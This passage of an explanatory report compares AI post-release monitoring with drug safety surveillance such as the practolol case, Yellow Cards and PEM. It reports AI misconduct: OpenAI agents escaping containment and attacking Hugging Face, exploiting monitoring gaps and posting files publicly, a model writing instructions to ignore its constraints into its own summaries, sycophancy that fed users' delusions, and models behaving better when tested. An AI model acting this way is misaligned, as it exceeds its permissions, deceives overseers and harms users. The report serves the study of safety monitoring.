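| Was it in a tracked category of OpenAI's framework? | No | No | Yes, cybersecurity |
| Did OpenAI already have a test? | No | Only for suicide and self-harm | For hacking ability |
| What went wrong? | Good scores outweighed testers' doubts | The relevant tests did not exist | Containment failed and monitoring had gaps |

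The break-in is the easiest to classify because it was a known type of harm. OpenAI did not entirely miss it, since the company knew that its models were good at hacking. The communication between agents during the break-in was less familiar, and OpenAI does not seem to have had a standard test for that beforehand.

OpenAI's release tests did not cover sycophancy or delusions, though both harms had been foreseen. Strictly speaking, sycophancy was not an unanticipated type of harm, because researchers elsewhere had already published tests for it. Delusions come closer to being one, because developers did not routinely test for them.

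These two cases resemble thalidomide more than practolol. In all three, some researchers already had the relevant knowledge, but the people who ran the tests had not acted on it. A company can fix that by reading more widely and asking outside specialists, but this would not have helped ICI with practolol in 1970.

### Do broad categories already cover these cases?

One could object that the lists are more complete than they look. A chatbot that encourages a delusion harmfully influences someone's beliefs, which seems to fall under harmful manipulation. Agents that escape a sandbox seem to fall under loss of control. On this view, developers had the right categories and only needed to apply them well.

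The objection is strongest for the break-in, because it would be hard to write a much better description in advance than OpenAI's. About six weeks before the attack, its Frontier Governance Framework defined loss of control to include a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user", and gave the example of a model that can find and exploit gaps in monitoring systems.

OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation, the "strategic distortion of human behavior," fits the chatbot cases less well. Its examples are influence operations and election interference, which people plan. Nobody planned to make ChatGPT users deluded, and a training mistake made the GPT-4o update sycophantic.

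Scale is another problem. The risks OpenAI assesses under this document include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion of losses, in a single incident. Delusions affect people one at a time, in separate conversations, so a model could harm thousands of users without causing any incident of that size. Practolol's injuries were similarly scattered, and no single clinic saw anything that looked like a disaster.

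Even a harm that fits a category goes undetected unless somebody tests or watches for it. OpenAI says that its approach to harmful manipulation "remains exploratory" and that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it. Its levels for loss of control, apart from self-improvement, are also exploratory. Google DeepMind has gone further and set a threshold for manipulation, but it concerns severe, large-scale harm, so ordinary flattery would fall well below it.

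ICI's toxicologists presumably had a heading for eye damage, but it did not help them detect practolol's harm, because none of the animals fell ill and nobody measured the patients' tears. Similarly, a heading for manipulation does not help an AI developer that never tests how its model responds to someone who believes that their dead brother is sending messages.

Broad categories are still useful because they make a particular team responsible and give staff a place to file an odd observation. If OpenAI's expert testers could have recorded their unease under a category that someone had to investigate before release, the update might have waited a few days. But developers cannot run a full set of tests and constant monitoring for every category. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

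### Has AI produced anything like practolol?

None of these AI harms was as new as practolol's syndrome, which even the most careful reader of the medical literature in 1970 could not have named. A careful reader could have named the kind of harm in each AI case at least a year in advance, and emotional attachment to a chatbot decades in advance.

One of the smaller incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 may be the closest to a real surprise. On a long task, a model can run out of room for the text it is working from, so it writes a summary and continues from that. According to IT-Online, an unreleased research model put unrelated instructions into these summaries, including instructions to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. People had long worried about models evading their instructions, but few would have thought of a model doing so through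 its own summaries. There is no report that the incident injured anyone.

These three cases are also a poor sample, because they are well known only because someone recognised the harm and connected it with an AI system. A harm that doctors still attribute to something else, as they did with practolol's dry eyes before 1974, could not be among them.

Sclerosing peritonitis began, on average, 201 weeks after a patient first took practolol. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so even its first users did not reach 201 weeks until October 2026, and most users started much later. If chatbots cause a harm that develops as slowly as the peritonitis did, most of the cases have not happened yet.

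## Monitoring AI systems in use: reports, logs and cohorts

A harm that no developer tested for can still be discovered after release if somebody is collecting the right information. Governments, researchers and AI companies now collect several kinds, which differ mainly in what has to happen before a harm is recorded. That was also the main difference between the Yellow Card scheme and PEM.

| Method | How a harm gets on record | What it tends to miss |
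|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Someone suspects the AI system and reports it | Harms with a more familiar explanation |
| Log searches for set categories | A conversation matches a listed description | Anything not on the list |
| Clustering of logs | Many conversations resemble one another | Rare patterns, and whatever happens to users afterwards |
| Trials and cohorts | Researchers measure how users are doing | Outcomes nobody measured, and rare or slow harms |

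### Incident reports

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit. Editors check each submission, usually against news articles, and group reports of the same incident. The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news.

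Both collections rely heavily on the press, so an incident usually appears in them only after somebody has blamed an AI system. Their totals are also hard to interpret, because a rise of 56 per cent could come from more harm, more people using AI or more interest from journalists. The number of Yellow Cards for practolol similarly rose after the publicity.

Some laws now require AI companies to report safety incidents. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The office also takes reports from the public, and its first annual summary is due in 2027.

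The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious damage to health. Under the Code of Practice, a company has ten days to report a death after it learns that its model was involved. Starting the deadline at that point works well for a cyberattack, but the deadline never starts if a user has a breakdown that everyone attributes to an existing illness, because the company doesn't learn that its model was involved.

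The MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, now runs the Yellow Card scheme. Its *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* explains that manufacturers must continuously monitor their medical devices, including those that use AI, and report safety incidents to the agency.

In the United States, such monitoring seems to be uncommon. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. These rules usually do not cover an ordinary chatbot, even if millions of people ask it about their health, because its maker does not sell it as a medical device.

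### Searching conversations for listed problems

AI companies can store what their product said to each user, which gives them a source of evidence that ICI never had. To search these logs, a company writes a description of a problem, such as a user showing signs of mania, and has a model check each conversation against it. OpenAI's 2025 estimates of psychosis and emotional attachment came from this kind of search. The method does not rely on complaints, so it can pick up harms that users do not recognise.

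One published example is a trial of ChatGPT by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A model checked every chatbot message for 18 types of helpful or socially improper behaviour. It found that the chatbot ignored the user's boundaries, for instance by failing to notice that the user was uncomfortable, in 3 per cent of text messages, on average, and in 14 per cent of messages from a voice version designed to be emotionally engaging.

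The researchers suggested that the chatbot may cut people off in spoken conversation before they have finished their thought, and that the checking model may count this as ignoring their boundaries. The count therefore may not indicate a serious fault in the voice version. Someone still has to read or listen to a sample of the conversations before drawing conclusions from it.

The more basic limitation is that a search for 18 listed behaviours gives no information about any others, however many conversations it covers. OpenAI's wider monitoring since the Hugging Face break-in helps with dangers that somebody has already described, and would have helped with the break-in itself.

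### Grouping conversations without a list

Anthropic built a system called Clio to look through real conversations with Claude for patterns that nobody had listed. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clio* that tests before release can find only the problems people think to look for. They wanted analysts to be able to start with broad questions and discover "unknown unknowns".

Clio first uses a model to write a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Another program converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts the conversations into a chosen number of groups, placing each conversation in the group whose average it most resembles. Finally, a model reads samples from the groups, writes a title and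 summary for each, and arranges the groups under broader headings.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94 per cent of them under the right heading, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. They also ran it on a million real conversations and found that web and mobile app development accounted for more than 10 per cent. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

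The system also found a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to produce spam for search engines. Anthropic banned the accounts, which were identified by the similarity between their conversations rather than by any single one. The evidence of practolol's harm was likewise spread across patients at different clinics, and a system that compared all their records might have connected the cases sooner.

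A harm to users would be harder to spot, since Clio groups conversations by topic. One group was titled "Interpret and analyze dreams, consciousness, and altered states". Conversations with a philosophy student and with a person losing touch with reality could both fall in that group, and an analyst reading the title would have no reason to worry about either.

Clio can also miss rare patterns. To protect privacy, it discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Suppose 70 conversations out of 100,000 showed signs of a delusion, and the minimum group size were 50. If all 70 landed in one group, an analyst could see the pattern. But delusions have many subjects, so the program would more likely spread the conversations among much larger groups about religion, physics or bereavement. The Committee on Safety of Medicines had a similar difficulty when staff filed the parts of practolol's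 syndrome under separate headings.

Even if Clio grouped conversations perfectly, it would show only what people typed. If a user stops sleeping, loses a job or enters hospital, Clio can detect this only if the user returns and mentions it, and then only as one conversation among many. Tamkin and colleagues' published results also leave out business customers, whose employees may use the same model all day.

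By 2026 Anthropic had renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and in August it announced a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with it. Outside auditors hired for the pilot reported that they could not identify any users. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue that the safeguards are inadequate and that such systems need formal privacy guarantees. If they are right, Anthropic may have to make the summaries vaguer or restrict who sees them, and either would make it harder for outsiders to notice something odd.

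### What happened to 981 chatbot users

To learn how users are doing, researchers have to ask or measure them. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, 981 people agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining one of three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or anything the user liked).

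The main results were scores on four questionnaires that the researchers had chosen beforehand. These covered loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble in the rest of a person's life.

After adjustment for time spent on the chatbot, people assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text, by at most about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. This advantage faded among people who used the chatbot longer. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who had open-ended ones.

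The most widely reported finding was that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. Fang and colleagues rightly call this link a correlation. Random assignment does not show whether heavier use caused these outcomes, because the participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone whose life got worse in the second week might have turned to the chatbot as a result.

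The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight average drop in loneliness over the four weeks could be due to holidays or the season. The baseline scores for dependence and problematic use came from the end of the first week, so they would already include any effect from the first few days.

Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the trial. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. People who develop delusions with a chatbot often seem to have talked to it for hours at a time, so the trial covered little of the use that most worries psychiatrists. It was also small for detecting a rare harm. If a chatbot caused a serious illness in one user in 1,000 within four weeks, there would be about a 63 per cent chance of at least one case among 981 people, and a single case would prove very little.

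In the trial, text was associated with more dependence than voice, although many people had expected a lifelike voice to make users more attached. The direction of the effect was surprising, but the researchers had chosen to measure that effect. None of the four scores was designed to show whether using the chatbot had led some people to stop taking a medicine or fall out with their families over money.

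Following users for longer and linking their use of an AI system to their health is still mostly an ambition. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (November 2026) recommends that developers watch for changes in how their systems behave and that the organisations using them check safety. It presents monitoring health outcomes as a goal "in the long term", and warns that the necessary data are split between organisations.

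### What drug regulation can teach AI developers

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has long studied the FDA, and the sociologist Daniel Benamouzig wrote a case study for a Microsoft project on how other industries test their products. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, they describe drug regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a possible veto. A company must run certain trials, and the regulator can use the results to stop it going further.

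In their account, the veto produces the evidence. A company cannot earn anything from a new drug without permission, so it pays for trials it might otherwise skip. Carpenter likewise said in an interview for Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* that without the FDA's veto there would be fewer randomised trials and less rigorous evidence. He was open to smaller trials and faster approval for some drugs, but thought regulators would then need to follow up after release.

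Companies have less incentive to do follow-up studies once they are selling a drug. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of the promises companies made when the FDA approved their new drugs in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. AI developers need no comparable approval to release a chatbot in Britain, the EU or the United States, so they would have even less incentive to keep a promise to monitor one.

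Regulators may also have to choose where to focus their effort. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, a summary of the project's eight case studies, reports that the pharmaceutical experts saw a potential trade-off between strict testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Practolol is a reason to protect funding for monitoring, since even the most expensive animal studies of the time would not have detected the syndrome.

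Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the FDA's system would transfer easily to the most advanced AI. The system works partly because regulators usually know what can go wrong with a drug. Researchers have studied liver damage for decades, for example, and can measure it and estimate its likelihood. With AI, people may identify some dangers without being able to estimate their probability, and may not foresee others at all. Carpenter and Ezell concede that drug regulators know where to look for "most of (perhaps not all of)" the risk. Practolol's syndrome was one of the exceptions, so drugs and AI differ less in this respect than the contrast suggests.

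Several groups have proposed copying, for AI, the monitoring that follows a drug's approval. In 2023 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advised the American government, called for a system for reporting adverse events from AI, according to Carpenter and Ezell. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) pointed to the FDA's central registry, to which companies must report failures and harm. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* stressed the public information the FDA produces, because AI companies have reasons to keep their own information private.

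A more recent proposal, *Beyond Training* (2026), calls monitoring after sale "the right structural model" for tracking what AI systems can do once they are in use. It would have a regulator run the reporting, since a company that misuses its own system cannot be trusted to report itself. It also argues that detecting rare, severe events matters more than tracking average performance.

Its models are FAERS and EudraVigilance, the American and European databases of adverse reactions to medicines. Both are large, but most of their reports come from people who suspected a medicine of causing harm, or from companies passing on such suspicions, so they are much closer to the Yellow Card scheme than to PEM. An AI version would be useful for detecting obvious harms, but would probably be slow to recognise harms like practolol's.

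### What an AI version of PEM would need

PEM worked from prescription records, which existed whether or not a patient had complained. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is the company's list of accounts. The company could draw a random sample from this list, but an outside body should check the sampling, because leaving out people who had closed their accounts would miss many of those who had been harmed. Researchers could also survey a random sample of the whole population about AI use and other topics. The survey would not depend on any company and would include people who use no AI, though participants might not know which model they had used.

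The question would have to be as neutral as the one on the green form. It would ask people to list anything noteworthy that had happened to their health, work, money or relationships in the past six months, without mentioning AI, because a questionnaire titled "Has your chatbot harmed you?" would mainly collect harms that people already suspected.

It is less clear who should answer. In PEM, the doctor filled in the form from the patient's notes, so patients who were too ill to reply could still be counted. Chatbots have no prescriber, so the questions would go to users. A user with a delusion may not regard it as an illness, and one in hospital may not open the email. Users could agree at the start to let researchers consult their medical records or write to a relative, but those who agree may be unusually healthy or cautious.

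Researchers would also need a comparison group of similar people who had not used the product, and staff who did not work for the company that made it. Developers could help with the comparison because they often release a feature to some users before others. If they chose the first users at random, the rest would form a proper control group. When OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update on a small share of users, for example, it could also have asked some of them later what had happened in their lives.

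Here is how the numbers might work. All the figures in this example are hypothetical.

A company offers a new companion feature and chooses 30,000 users by lottery to receive it immediately. Another 30,000 have to wait. Six months later an independent unit sends everyone the same neutral questionnaire, and half reply, which gives 15,000 answers from each group. In the waiting group, 4 per cent report new sleep problems bad enough to see a doctor. Among those with the feature, the figure is 5 per cent:

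15,000 × 0.04 = 600

15,000 × 0.05 = 750

A gap of 150 is much larger than chance would normally produce. Even if the unit compared 200 kinds of event and the feature were harmless, the probability that any would show such a clear difference is less than 1 per cent. The unit would have good reason to telephone some of the 750 for details.

The company would have learned almost nothing from complaints. The feature would have disturbed the sleep of about 300 of the 30,000 people who received it. If one in 100 of those 300 had suspected that the chatbot was the cause, and half of those had reported it, the company would have received one or two complaints.

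The same study would be too small for a rare illness. If one person in 5,000 normally has a first psychotic episode within six months and the feature doubles that risk, the unit would expect three cases in the waiting group and six in the other. But chance alone would produce six or more cases about one time in 12 in a group where three were expected. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the doubling, the unit would need about 118,000 replies per group, according to the formula for comparing two groups in a trial. At the same response rate, it would have to send about 470,000 questionnaires.

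PEM could never have done that, because some drugs had only a few thousand patients and every form went by post. But 470,000 people would be only about 0.06 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025. With enough money and legal authority, an independent unit could look for much rarer harms from a popular chatbot than Inman could from a new drug.

### When the product keeps changing

*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), a report on a workshop with researchers from several fields, warns against pushing the comparison with drugs too far, because AI systems change over time and behave differently in different settings. A practolol tablet from 1974 contained the same drug as one from 1970, but the GPT-4o update was in general use for only a few days. A questionnaire covering six months would mix its effects with those of the versions before and after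 it.

Carpenter and Ezell describe the same difficulty for regulators. Thousands of patients' experiences with a drug can be pooled because they all took the same drug. But other companies can retrain an AI model or build it into their own products, and each change may alter the risk, so it is hard to know whether a report about one version applies to another.

AI companies could keep better records than pharmacies in one respect. A pharmacist knows that a patient collected the tablets but not whether they swallowed them, while a developer can record exactly which version answered each message. If developers kept these records for years, researchers could study slow harms by comparing people according to the versions they had used, even if the companies had deleted the conversations.

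The workshop report also notes that researchers can measure an effect without fully understanding what causes it. Doctors established that practolol caused the syndrome, for example, but never agreed on how. A unit could likewise find that users with the companion feature slept badly, even if it didn't know which line of the feature's instructions caused this.

Some medical regulators already deal with products that change. MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* examines plans in which a manufacturer sets out, before sale, what it intends to update and how it will check each change. The agency also wants monitoring after sale to complement pre-sale evidence, because controlled tests alone do not adequately show how a device performs in real use.

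### Who counts as exposed?

Doctors prescribed practolol in milligrams per day, but chatbot use has no obvious unit of dose. Fang and colleagues measured minutes rather than messages because people tend to type several questions in one message but speak them one at a time. But 20 minutes spent debugging a program is surely a different exposure from 20 minutes spent talking to a chatbot imitating a dead brother. Many people also use AI without choosing to, through a search engine or a company's customer service.

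People unexposed to AI are getting harder to find. Before the trial began, 47 per cent of participants used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, and 35 per cent used other general assistants more than a few times a week. People who avoid AI altogether probably differ from the rest in age, work and attitudes, so they make a poor comparison group. A waiting-list control group does not entirely solve the problem, because people on the list can use a competitor's app.

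Researchers can work around part of the problem by comparing light users with heavy ones, users of one chatbot with users of another, or each person with their own past, much as Kubota compared the first month on a drug with later months. But comparing chatbots with each other shows no difference if they all cause the same harm, and comparing early and late use works badly for a harm that takes years to develop. Randomly delaying a feature is better, but it can reveal only the effect of that feature, not of chatbots as a whole.

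Privacy makes long follow-up harder still. The unit would have to know that a particular person used a particular product and later fell ill, and Clio is designed to remove the details needed for this. PEM protected privacy by having the doctor keep the half of the form with the patient's name. For AI, a trusted body could hold the key that links accounts to health records and give researchers only coded data. That would need users' consent or a specific law, and relying on consent would bring back the problem of who agrees to take part.

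### Harms that cannot wait for a count

PEM compares numbers of events, so it can start only after some people have been hurt. This is acceptable for sore eyes or bad sleep if the study is quick, but PEM is no use for a disaster that happens once. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days, and a questionnaire sent every six months would not have helped stop them.

Compulsory incident reports suit such cases better, because someone usually notices a break-in or an escaped agent, and a near miss can serve as a warning. In April 2026, one of OpenAI's agents put files on the public internet. Nobody was hurt, but if a rule had made the company report the episode promptly, others might have asked before the July break-in what larger groups of agents would do.

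The other reply is to look more widely before release. Developers already use red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators apply to banks, which estimate how a bank would cope with an imagined crisis. Regulators ran such tests before the financial crisis of 2008 but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red-teaming is likewise biased towards dangers that somebody has already imagined.

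A more open-ended test would give the model realistic work for days or weeks and record everything unusual, much as Skegg and Doll wanted doctors in drug trials to record every event. Carpenter and Ezell mention testing "in the wild" and studying a model's internal workings as ways to find what ordinary tests miss. They also warn that a model may behave better when tested than in use, a problem drug trials do not have because a drug cannot react to being tested.

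Releasing a model first to a few thousand people, or giving a small number of agents limited permissions, would allow more time to investigate odd observations and limit the damage from an early failure, but it would not reveal a harm that takes four years to appear.
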